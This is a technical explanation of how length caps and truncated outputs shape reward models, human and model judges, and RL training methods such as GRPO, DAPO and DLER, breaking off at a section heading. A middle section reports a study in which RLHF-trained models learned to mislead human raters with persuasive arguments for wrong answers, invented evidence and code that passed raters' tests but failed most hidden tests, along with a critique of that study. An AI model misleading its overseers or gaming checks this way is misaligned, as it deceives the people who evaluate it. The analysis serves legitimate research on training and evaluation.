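A truncated output is as long as the cap allows, and many reward models give longer text higher scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and machine-written conversations (RLCD). For each prompt, they sampled eight outputs and calculated the correlation between length and score among those eight.

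| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

With a correlation of 0.72 between length and score, an output one standard deviation longer than average has an expected score 0.72 standard deviations above average. If the cap cuts off such an output, the remaining text still has most of the length that goes with a high score. It will score below a short finished answer only if the missing ending lowers its score by more than the extra length raises it.

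The Stack Exchange experiment suggests that the reward lost to truncation can be small. Singhal and colleagues capped outputs at 256 tokens, and the mean length after PPO was 257 (the extra token is probably a counting difference), so practically every output must have reached the cap. Some of the answers they print stop mid-sentence. Yet the mean reward rose from 0.05 to 0.74, and a panel of OpenAI models used in place of human raters preferred the new answers to the old ones 58% of the time.

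This does not isolate the effect of the cut, because PPO also changed the content of the answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length from before and after PPO, about 53% of the reward gain on Stack Exchange remained. For WebGPT only 2% remained, so nearly all of that gain came from writing more. A direct test would score the same response with and without its last few sentences. The token-by-token scores from Huang and colleagues amount to such a test for one summary. The score fell steeply there, but it was measured at positions without EOS. If a program adds EOS to the truncated text before scoring it, the reward model's score comes from a position that training covered, and the result could be quite different.

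The preference for length is much stronger in the reward models than in the data. Always choosing the longer response would match the recorded preference in only 56% to 63% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models learned little from most of them. The models became confident mostly on pairs where the longer response was preferred, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter one was preferred.

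Balancing the data by length can reduce a reward model's preference for longer responses. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The mean output after PPO fell to 148 tokens, well below the cap, and simulated raters preferred these answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time, although the reward model's accuracy had dropped from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The preference for length also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. A reward model trained on harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest answer.

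When a reward model favours length and training includes an EOS penalty, each extra sentence tends to raise the score until the output passes the cap and gets the penalty. Stopping just below the cap therefore earns the most reward. Stiennon and colleagues report that their trained models tended to write summaries near the upper end of the permitted length. Length explained only part of the improvement. After the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before.

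## Human raters and judges who see only part of a text

A reward model's scores for unfinished answers depend partly on what the raters who compared its training examples thought they were judging. A rater who receives a truncated answer could judge the quality of the visible text, the likely quality of the complete answer, or the usefulness of the text as delivered, and this choice can change which answer they prefer.

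### One pair of answers

Suppose someone asks which of two phone plans is cheaper over two years. One costs $30 a month plus a $60 setup fee, and the other costs $35 a month with no fee. Answer A correctly calculates that the first plan costs 24 × 30 + 60 = $780, but reaches the length limit while working on the second. Answer B is complete, but it compares only the monthly prices and overlooks the setup fee. It recommends the first plan, which happens to be right.

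| What the rater judges | Preferred answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the visible text | A | The calculation is correct and includes the fee |
| Likely quality of the complete answer | Probably A | Only one multiplication and a comparison are missing, though either could go wrong |
| Usefulness of the text as delivered | B | It names the cheaper plan, and A does not |

If users will face the same length limit, raters should judge the truncated text as users would receive it. Otherwise, developers want to know how good the complete answer would have been, which raters have to guess. The quality of the visible text is easier to judge, but it doesn't establish either how useful the truncated answer is or how good the complete one would have been.

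Without a clear instruction, raters may split between two answers, A and B. If 70% choose A and 30% choose B, the loss that trains the reward model is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70. If the split is even, training pushes the reward model toward equal scores for the two answers, even if every rater had a clear preference.

### What raters were told

Direct evidence on how people rate truncated answers is scarce. Ziegler and colleagues gave their raters no instructions about text that breaks off. Raters had to pick the most positive or the most vividly descriptive story continuation. A good summary had to be useful, state the important points accurately and make sense on its own.

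Because of the trimming rules, the raters rarely saw an obvious cut, though some samples were slightly incomplete. In one, a policeman introduces himself as Detective Inspector Jones and the text stops before the closing quotation mark. The project also shortened the source texts to at most 500 tokens, ending at a line break. A summary could therefore cover everything in the shortened article and still leave out the main point of the full one.

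Raters may also replace a difficult judgement with an easier one. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is quick. Raters with no rule for truncated text might likewise judge it by whatever is easiest to check.

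Stiennon and colleagues came closer to specifying the question. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, which amounts to judging the text as delivered. Before comparing two summaries, raters read each one without the post and wrote down what they understood. The listed criteria (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style) don't mention cut-off text. On a separate set of seven-point scales, a summary that stops early could get 7 for accuracy if everything in it is true but 4 or less for coverage if an important point is missing, a difference that a single overall preference wouldn't show.

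### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares five judges' scores for 35 truncated and 365 finished responses from an AI dental hygiene coach. All five gave the truncated responses lower average scores for following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68. Four also gave them clearly lower scores for relevance. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored the truncated responses slightly higher for completeness, at 0.807 against 0.781.

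With only 35 truncated responses, that small difference could be chance. It is still surprising that the score did not fall, since truncation damages completeness more directly than any other quality. All five judges also reported more hallucination (invented content) in the truncated responses, although cutting a text adds no false statements. The truncated responses may have been worse in other ways, or the abrupt endings may have led the judges to rate the rest of each response more harshly. Scoring the same responses with and without their endings would distinguish between these explanations.

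In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), low output caps truncated 65% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 57% of responses to MedQA, a medical one. The judge scored the truncated text as it stood, typically giving it 0 or 1, where 2 meant a correct answer. On MMLU, the judge marked the four tested models' answers correct 11 to 24 percentage points less often than a program that compared answer letters. On MedQA, it marked the two larger models' answers correct more often than the program did, which the paper attributes to the judge favoring fluent medical prose. Truncation was therefore only one source of disagreement between the judge and the program.

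A judge can receive a shortened copy of a finished answer. The judge in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, originally saw only the first 500 characters of each answer and the first 300 of the reference answer. The researchers had not disclosed this limit and later removed it. A judge that sees only the shortened copy cannot tell whether the answering model failed to finish or the grading software cut the ending.

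*JudgeBench* (2024), a test of judges, included two judges with context windows of only 2,048 tokens, so the software removed the beginnings of the answers and kept the ends, where the final answer usually was. This can remove the reasoning that supports the final answer. *JudgeBench* lists truncation among three reasons for these judges' poor results.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) finds that judges of computer code are less accurate on examples that exceed their context window and have to be shortened. The drop in accuracy is often large for judges with small windows. Longer examples may also be harder to judge, so the shortening may not explain the whole drop.

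### The models that seemed to mislead people

A dispute over an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) shows how much missing text can matter. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. They called this effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") and said that it arose under a standard training procedure.

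In one task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO, using either a reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

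People then rated outputs from before and after this training. Raters of the story task could consult the story but had only three minutes. Raters of programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. In all three setups, approval rose but accuracy barely improved.

| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
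| Raters' error rate before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more persuasive. One program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

### What the training program left out

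Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that the procedure was far from standard. The training program kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, although the stories averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the right answer, it estimated that 88.6% of those in the training set did not. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 95% of the training questions correctly when it had the whole story.

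The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could not check quotations or claims about the plot. They therefore could not recognize the right answer, which the model trained on their rewards often could not find.

Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published starting model chose B in 88.5% of cases.

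They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a larger context window, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also revised the prompts, telling the model to reason before answering. In an ablation run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

| Run | Story given to the model | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy after training | Reward up, accuracy down? |
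|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | first 482 tokens | none | about 50% | yes |
| All changes | full | full | 72% | no |
| Ablation | shortened | none | close to chance (50%) | no |

With all the changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It was lower in the ablation, which left the stories out again, and this is good evidence that the missing text held accuracy down. But the original pattern did not return in the ablation, which counts against the critique's strongest claim, that missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately.

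The ablation also does not show whether people would have found the model more convincing. The critique's test was for rising reward with falling accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues' main finding was rising approval with little change in accuracy. A model that stays near chance while its arguments become more persuasive would still fit that finding. Only human raters could test this, and the replication had none. It also covered just one of the three setups, because each run needed eight large GPUs for about three days.

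In another experiment in the original paper, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and the raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the cuts had not made learning impossible, and the flawed reward mattered too.

### Whether the missing text was realistic

In a reply included in a longer version of the critique, the original authors say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies may lack the computing power for long contexts, even if the leading laboratories have it. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They regard the flaws in the reward models as part of the experiment's design and the deception of human raters as an unintended result.

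The comparison with hurried people is partly justified. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a rater with three minutes could read only a fifth of it. But a rater can search the story for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier debate experiments that the authors cite had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also point out that the original paper did not mention withholding the story from the reward model or shortening the stories.

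The argument that truncation is common is weaker. Although other developers may make the same cut, a person who asks about a story normally wants an answer based on all of it. The 482-token limit saved computation and was not part of the question-answering task. The experiment is therefore better evidence about RLHF with severely incomplete information than about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment measures how strong the effect is in practice.

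### Cut prompts and cut programs

All the evidence from the story task concerns missing input. The model's arguments could be complete and still be based on a tenth of the story. The programming task had cuts to both input and output. According to Chandna and colleagues, the 384-token prompt limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a separate 384-token limit applied to the programs.

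A model that sees only part of a problem might write a more complicated program to cover requirements it has to guess. A model whose long programs get cut off might learn to write denser ones, since a program without its ending will usually fail its tests and get no reward. Either effect could make programs harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues found that incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow after training.

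Neither explanation has been tested, because Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there. A reward for passing the two simplest tests already favours programs that work only on simple cases. Retraining with a higher output cap and the same two tests would show whether the cap made the programs less readable.

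In the replication of the story task, truncated output had one clear effect, a dip in accuracy during the first 75 of 536 steps. The revised prompt asked for reasoning first, so some responses reached the token limit before stating an answer, and these became more common early in training. Accuracy recovered as the model learned the format. It started at 36% and ended at about 70%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the low starting figure suggests that many early responses contained no readable answer. Part of the overall gain therefore probably came from learning to state an answer before the limit.

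## Scoring a truncated output as wrong

Most training programs treat a truncated output like any other wrong answer because a verifier, unlike a human rater, usually can't give partial credit for an unfinished answer. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, gives the typical rewards as 1 for a correct output and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. The choice between 0 and −1 makes no difference in GRPO.

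Some programs can still count a truncated response as correct if they can extract the answer from it, as in the tests in *GlyphBench* (2026). This helps a model that states its answer and then reaches the length limit while checking it.

A small extra reward can also separate truncated outputs from wrong answers. *PAEC* gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for ending with an answer in the required format. Suppose a group has four finished wrong answers in that format, which earn 0.05 each, and four truncated outputs, which earn 0. If the program normalizes the combined reward, the wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the truncated outputs get −1, the same advantages that right and wrong answers would get in an evenly split group. GRPO then reinforces the wrong answers because they finished.

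### Two ways to raise the reward

In the Skywork report, He and colleagues work out what a model can gain from a reward of 0 for truncated outputs. For a prompt x, let y be an output, |y| its length and T the cap. The reward r is 1 if the output is finished and right, and 0 otherwise. Outputs longer than T contribute nothing to the average, so

E[r] = P(|y| ≤ T) × E[r given |y| ≤ T]

or, in words,

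expected reward = probability of finishing × accuracy of finished outputs.

The training objective is the average of this quantity over all prompts. A model can raise it by answering more accurately within the cap or simply by finishing more often.

When truncated outputs are scored as wrong, the expected reward can rise even as finished answers become less accurate. If 60% of outputs finish and 70% of those are right, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If 90% finish and 60% of those are right, it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than a quarter higher. With 90% finishing, the accuracy of finished answers could drop to about 47% before the reward fell below 0.42.

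Whether the second model is better depends on the length limit in use. Suppose half of each model's truncated outputs would have ended correctly without a cap. With no cap, the first model would then be right 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62% of the time and the second 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 59%. Users with no cap would get slightly fewer right answers from the second model, but users with the same cap as in training would get many more.

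### Skywork's first hundred steps

He and colleagues derived the formula to explain a pattern in their own training run. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model from a series that averages more than 10,000 tokens on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, and trained it in several stages to make Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. The first stage capped outputs at about 8,000 tokens (8K), which truncated about 40% of them at the start.

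Over the first 100 steps, the average reward rose while the truncation rate and the accuracy of finished outputs both fell sharply. Accuracy then began to rise slightly. He and colleagues conclude that the early gain in reward came mainly from the model finishing more often, and that the model only later became more accurate within the cap.

The drop in accuracy may not mean the model was reasoning worse. Hard problems tend to need longer outputs, so a falling truncation rate brings more answers to hard problems into the average. Suppose a model always finishes on an easy prompt and is right 90% of the time. On a hard prompt it finishes 20% of the time, and 30% of those answers are right. With equal numbers of attempts at each, 80% of the finished outputs are right. If the model learns to finish 80% of its attempts at the hard prompt, and its finished answers to each prompt are right as often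 as before, the share of all finished outputs that are right falls to 63%. The average reward rises from 0.48 to 0.57. Skywork's curve could reflect this shift, worse reasoning or both.

A test with a higher length limit gives better evidence of the model's ability. With a limit of 32K tokens, the model from the end of the first stage was about as accurate on AIME 2024 as the starting model, though its average output had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. He and colleagues tried masking truncated outputs but kept the zero reward, and the model's outputs grew longer and more accurate again in later stages with higher limits.

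### One group of eight

The formula describes averages over many outputs, but the effect on individual outputs is easier to see in a single group. Suppose GRPO samples eight outputs for one prompt. Three finish with the right answer, two finish with a wrong one, and the cap truncates the other three. With a higher cap, two of those three would have been right.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and every other output has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

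| Outputs | Reward with the cap | Advantage with the cap | Advantage without a cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 finished, right | 1 | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| 2 finished, wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −1.29 |
| 2 truncated, would have been right | 0 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| 1 truncated, would have been wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −1.29 |

The cap turns the advantage from positive to negative for the two truncated outputs that would have been right. Among the outputs that finished, the three right answers gain more because fewer outputs are now scored as right, and the two wrong answers lose less because the group's average reward is lower.

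Scoring truncated outputs as wrong can have a large effect on length. Suppose a group has three right answers averaging 3,000 tokens, two wrong ones averaging 4,000, and three outputs truncated at a cap of 8,000. The outputs with a positive advantage then average 3,000 tokens and the outputs with a negative advantage average 6,400, so GRPO pushes towards shorter outputs. If there were no cap and the three truncated outputs had all ended at 9,000 tokens, two of them right and one wrong, the right answers would average 5,400 tokens and the wrong ones 5,667, leaving almost no push either way. *Cliff* describes the same effect, in which overlong rollouts almost always get a reward of 0 and a negative advantage, which restrains the growth of outputs.

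The effect of truncated outputs on the update also depends on how the program averages over tokens. The original GRPO first averages within each output, so the three truncated outputs have three eighths of the weight. *DAPO* and Skywork average over all tokens together, so longer outputs count for more. In this example, the truncated outputs contain 24,000 of the 41,000 tokens, which gives them 59% of the weight. *DAPO* made this change partly to penalize gibberish and repetition in very long outputs more effectively, but the change also increases the penalty on sound reasoning that runs past the cap.

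### Groups in which every output scores zero

If the cap truncates all eight outputs in a group, the model learns nothing from the group, just as when all eight are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, in which a cap of 256 tokens truncated every output and the model learned nothing. In a later version with a cap of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of outputs were truncated and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. A flat reward like the one in the first run can look like a fault in the reward function or the learning rate, so the truncation rate is worth checking early.

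More often, only some groups contain nothing but zero scores. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models to give shorter answers by capping outputs at 4,000 tokens and giving anything longer a reward of 0. It sampled 16 outputs per prompt. At the start of training, all 16 outputs scored 0 for nearly half of the prompts, mainly because all of them were too long.

All 16 outputs for a prompt can score zero even if the model is good at the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time when its length isn't capped, but only 5% of its outputs finish within the cap, and those are just as accurate. Each output then has a 3.5% chance of a reward, and the chance that all 16 score zero is 0.965¹⁶, or about 57%. When that happens, the rewards are the same as for a problem the model doesn't know how to solve.

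The harm from an all-zero group is indirect. The model learns only from the remaining groups, which tend to come from easier prompts that it can already solve briefly. This learning also affects its answers to hard prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Later in training, Liu and colleagues also found that all 16 outputs were right for nearly 40% of the prompts in a batch. These were usually easy prompts with very short answers. Such groups have zero advantages too, but Liu and colleagues blame their growing share for the model's tendency to settle on overly short outputs. Without a correction, the average length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap.

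DLER corrects this with dynamic sampling, a method taken from DAPO. The program discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples other prompts until the batch is full. As outputs get shorter, some begin to finish on harder prompts, which then enter the batches. In DLER, average length first fell quickly and then rose gradually towards the cap. Generating the discarded outputs still takes computation. For example, a group of 16 outputs that all reach a 4,000-token cap uses 64,000 tokens. DAPO reports that its run still reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling, partly because the longest outputs usually determine how long a batch takes.

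### Arguments for and against a zero

DAPO objects to the default because penalizing sound reasoning solely for its length may confuse the model about whether the reasoning is valid. The example of eight outputs suggests that the penalty falls mainly on steps that only the long outputs contain, such as a second method or a check of the result. If the two truncated outputs that would have been right began with the same steps as the three finished right ones, those shared steps would have a total advantage of 3 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77 = +2.32 and would still become more likely. If a difficult problem requires the steps found only in long outputs, those steps may never appear in a rewarded output.

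This objection is weaker when users will face the same cap, since they would get no answer either. Brevity can also be valuable when the cap exists only to save computation. Skywork's first-stage model used less than half as many tokens with about the same accuracy. In DLER, much of the reduction in length came from answers that were wrong anyway. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 245 reasoning steps in right answers and 736 in wrong ones, and training reduced these averages to 108 and 131. The drop doesn't show which of the removed steps were useful, but it suggests that long outputs often contained much unproductive searching.

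### A plain cut as the length penalty

Researchers who want shorter answers often add a separate length penalty to the reward. Liu and colleagues asked whether it would be enough to cut answers off at a length limit and give the truncated ones zero reward. Earlier attempts at this had lost accuracy, but Liu and colleagues suspected that the optimization method was the cause, rather than the zero reward.

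They used 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems to train two small models that DeepSeek had derived from its R1 reasoning model. With ordinary GRPO and a 4,000-token cap, the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs became shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. Dynamic sampling was one of three changes to the training method, and the other two affect the size of the updates.

One change is to normalize advantages over the whole batch. The program still subtracts the group's mean reward, but it divides by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. In a group of 16 with only one right answer, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation reduces this ratio to 1.88. This matters under a tight cap because a lone success may be a lucky guess or an unusually short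 solution. With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 percentage points above GRPO's at a similar length, though still below the starting model's.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that truncation increases the variance of the rewards and so biases GRPO's advantages. Their proof is doubtful because they compare a normalized advantage with an unnormalized one and therefore treat a change of scale as bias. The comparison between the two training runs is better evidence for the change.

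The remaining change lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Liu and colleagues raised the limit on a token's gain in probability from the usual 20% to 28%. Only about 1% of tokens reached the limit, but these included words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. With the old limit, the model's outputs became less varied as training went on.

With all three changes, both models became more accurate on all five mathematics tests, while their outputs shrank by about 70% or more. The table also includes a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, trained with a 6,000-token cap and an even looser limit on probability gains. All tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

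| Accuracy before → after | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Nemotron-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 84.3% → 87.0% | 93.6% → 94.2% | 95.4% → 95.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 66.4% → 63.5% |
| AMC | 62.0% → 70.5% | 82.9% → 84.4% | 88.3% → 88.5% |
| Minerva | 38.4% → 43.6% | 49.8% → 53.9% | 52.4% → 54.3% |
| Olympiad | 44.1% → 48.3% | 58.2% → 60.5% | 64.3% → 65.6% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 10,499 → 2,466 | 7,747 → 2,405 | 5,996 → 2,735 |

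These results show that training with a plain cut doesn't always make a model less accurate than it was before. But the starting models had none of the extra training, so comparing against them can't rule out that the cap limited the gains. A run with the same three changes and a higher cap might have gained more.

Nemotron-8B lost accuracy on AIME 2024, where its outputs had averaged 9,899 tokens before training. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to public training problems that were too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the accuracy by adding only the largest parameter changes from training, scaled down, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, but its average output on this test grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013. The cap may therefore have removed some reasoning that the model needed.

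Liu and colleagues also combined their training method with more elaborate length penalties. These gave different trade-offs between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than simple truncation. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the length limit, whereas two of the alternatives, L1-Max and Laser, need full-length outputs.

### A zero without a negative advantage

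A reward of 0 lowers an output's probability only when the baseline is above 0. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, removed the baseline. They gave correct outputs of up to 3,500 tokens a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and used these rewards directly as the multiplier Ψ, which amounts to training the model on its own short, correct answers. In the group of eight, the three finished correct answers would become more likely and the other five would contribute nothing to the update.

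Zhao and colleagues used the same two DeepSeek models. Across five mathematics tests, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9% while its average length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. The larger model's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8% and its average length from 8,199 tokens to 2,454. A model can therefore learn to be brief without negative advantages for long outputs, as long as only short correct outputs earn a reward.

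Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ThinkPrune, a GRPO-based method that also gives a reward of 1 only for correct answers within a length limit. ThinkPrune's smaller model scored 56.8% with an average of 2,806 tokens. They suspect that GRPO's normalization penalizes outputs that would have been right if they had been slightly shorter. Their method also differs from ThinkPrune in other ways, so the comparison does not establish what caused the difference in results.

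With the simpler method, very short answers had too much influence when the program divided each output's contribution by that output's length, and after about 250 steps both length and accuracy were close to zero. Dividing by the length of the longest output in the batch prevented this. A cap of 3,500 tokens did as well as one of 4,000, but a cap of 3,000 lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Truncation rates during training

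In the PAEC experiments, which capped outputs at 3,072 tokens, the truncation rate fell rapidly from about a tenth and stayed low for the rest of the 720 steps. *PAEC* describes the cap as an implicit selection pressure against very long outputs. Outputs became shorter early on with every training method compared, then grew slightly longer again with methods that preserve more variety.

The final tests allowed 8,192 tokens, so the training cap was not part of the task. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests still rose from 17.8% to 30.3% with ordinary GRPO, and to 32.7% with PAEC's own method. *PAEC* acknowledges that a larger limit might help models that depend on longer reasoning, but leaves that experiment to future work.

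Truncation does not always become rarer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded answers to legal and financial questions during training, with answers capped at 5,000 tokens. The average length rose to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 for legal questions and 2,400 for financial ones. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers were truncated, depending on the run.

The rise suggests that these responses lost little credit for a missing ending. A legal answer can cover most of the important points before it breaks off, whereas a mathematics output without its final number usually gets no credit. The paper cautions that its data can't show whether the extra text was useful or merely exploited the graders' preferences.

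## Leaving truncated outputs out of the update

Instead of scoring a truncated output, a training program can set the output's advantage to 0, so that the update does not directly make any of its tokens more or less likely. Researchers call this masking or, following *DAPO*, overlong filtering. Masking saves no generation time, because the program still generates the output up to the cap before discarding it.

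### The argument for masking

Truncation hides whether an output would have been correct. The argument for leaving truncated outputs out of the update is that a wrong label does more harm than a missing one, because wrong labels add what *DAPO* calls reward noise. If both claims are true, the program should drop truncated outputs.

This conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that dropping the outputs does no damage of its own. Truncated outputs are the longest ones and tend to come from hard problems, so dropping them trains the model on a different mix of attempts from the one it produces.

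Whether masking truncated outputs is better than giving them a reward of 0 depends on how often they would have been right. In GRPO, an output has an advantage of 0 if its reward equals the group's average, so masking a truncated output amounts to guessing that it was about as good as the others. Giving it a reward of 0 amounts to guessing that it was wrong. Suppose 60% of the finished outputs for a prompt are right. The average is the better guess if more than 30% of the truncated outputs would also have been right, since 30% is halfway between 0 and 60%. Below that, 0 is the better guess.

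Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that very long outputs are often wrong, so a reward of 0 can be a fairly good guess for a truncated output, even when the cap exists only to save computation.

### Before or after the average

In the Skywork report, He and colleagues define two versions of masking. Let F be the set of finished outputs for a prompt. If the program removes the truncated outputs before it calculates the average, each finished output i gets

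Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r over F) / (std of r over F)

If it removes them after calculating the average, they still count as zeros in the mean and the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r over all G outputs) / (std of r over all G outputs)

Both versions set Aᵢ to 0 for every truncated output.

The earlier group of eight had three right answers, two wrong ones and three truncated outputs. Removing the truncated outputs before computing the mean and standard deviation leaves five outputs, with a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Removing them afterwards keeps the original mean of 0.375 and standard deviation of 0.484.

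| Outputs | Advantage without masking | Removed before averaging | Removed after averaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 finished, right | +1.29 | +0.82 | +1.29 |
| 2 finished, wrong | −0.77 | −1.22 | −0.77 |
| 3 truncated | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the group | 0 | 0 | +2.32 |

If truncated outputs are removed after the average reward is computed, the advantages of the remaining outputs no longer add up to zero. On balance, the update makes the finished outputs more likely, which leaves some pressure on the model to finish.

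The product formula from the Skywork report shows how much pressure to finish remains with masking. Let P be the probability of finishing and a the accuracy of finished outputs. Without masking, the expected reward is P × a, so a small increase in P is worth a per unit. With masking and a baseline b, training follows the slope of P × (a − b), holding b fixed, so a small increase in P is worth a − b per unit. If the program removes truncated outputs before averaging, b equals a, and finishing more often is worth nothing. If it removes them afterwards, b equals P × a, and finishing more often is worth a × (1 − P). In that case, the pressure to finish is the original pressure multiplied by the truncation rate, which is three eighths in this group, so the pressure fades as truncated outputs become rarer.

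Removing truncated outputs before averaging can even favour outputs that don't finish. In the group of eight, a right answer has an advantage of 0.82, a wrong answer −1.22 and a truncated output 0. An attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected advantage of 0.3 × 0.82 − 0.7 × 1.22 = −0.61 if it finishes, so it does better by reaching the cap. Finishing is better only if the chance of being right is above 60%, the accuracy of the group's finished outputs. Removing truncated outputs after averaging lowers this threshold to 37.5%. Without masking there is no threshold, because a truncated output never scores better than a wrong answer.

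### DAPO's six points

The best-known result in favour of masking comes from *DAPO*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with a cap of 20,480 tokens. Before training, this base model could solve almost none of the AIME 2024 competition problems. They report the average score over 32 attempts at each problem as they added each part of their method.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---:|
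| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + masking | 36 |
| + looser limit on gains in probability | 38 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The table is cumulative, so the 6-point gain comes from adding masking to plain GRPO. The gain might have been smaller if masking had been added last, since several of the other changes also affect long outputs. *DAPO* also reports that masking made training more stable.

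The final method, which scored 50, apparently doesn't include masking, although the plus signs suggest it does. According to an FAQ in *Recipe*, a documentation page for verl, the training library that the DAPO team used, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without masking. The FAQ's explanation is that masking is "somehow overlapping" with the soft length penalty in how the model learns from its longest outputs. The library's own version of the recipe also leaves masking out.

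The score of 36 is still evidence that masking helped plain GRPO at this cap, but the score of 50 is little evidence about masking. The FAQ also makes the row for the soft penalty harder to interpret. If the researchers stopped masking when they introduced the penalty, the 3-point difference between those rows reflects replacing masking with the penalty rather than using both.

### Skywork's comparison of three methods

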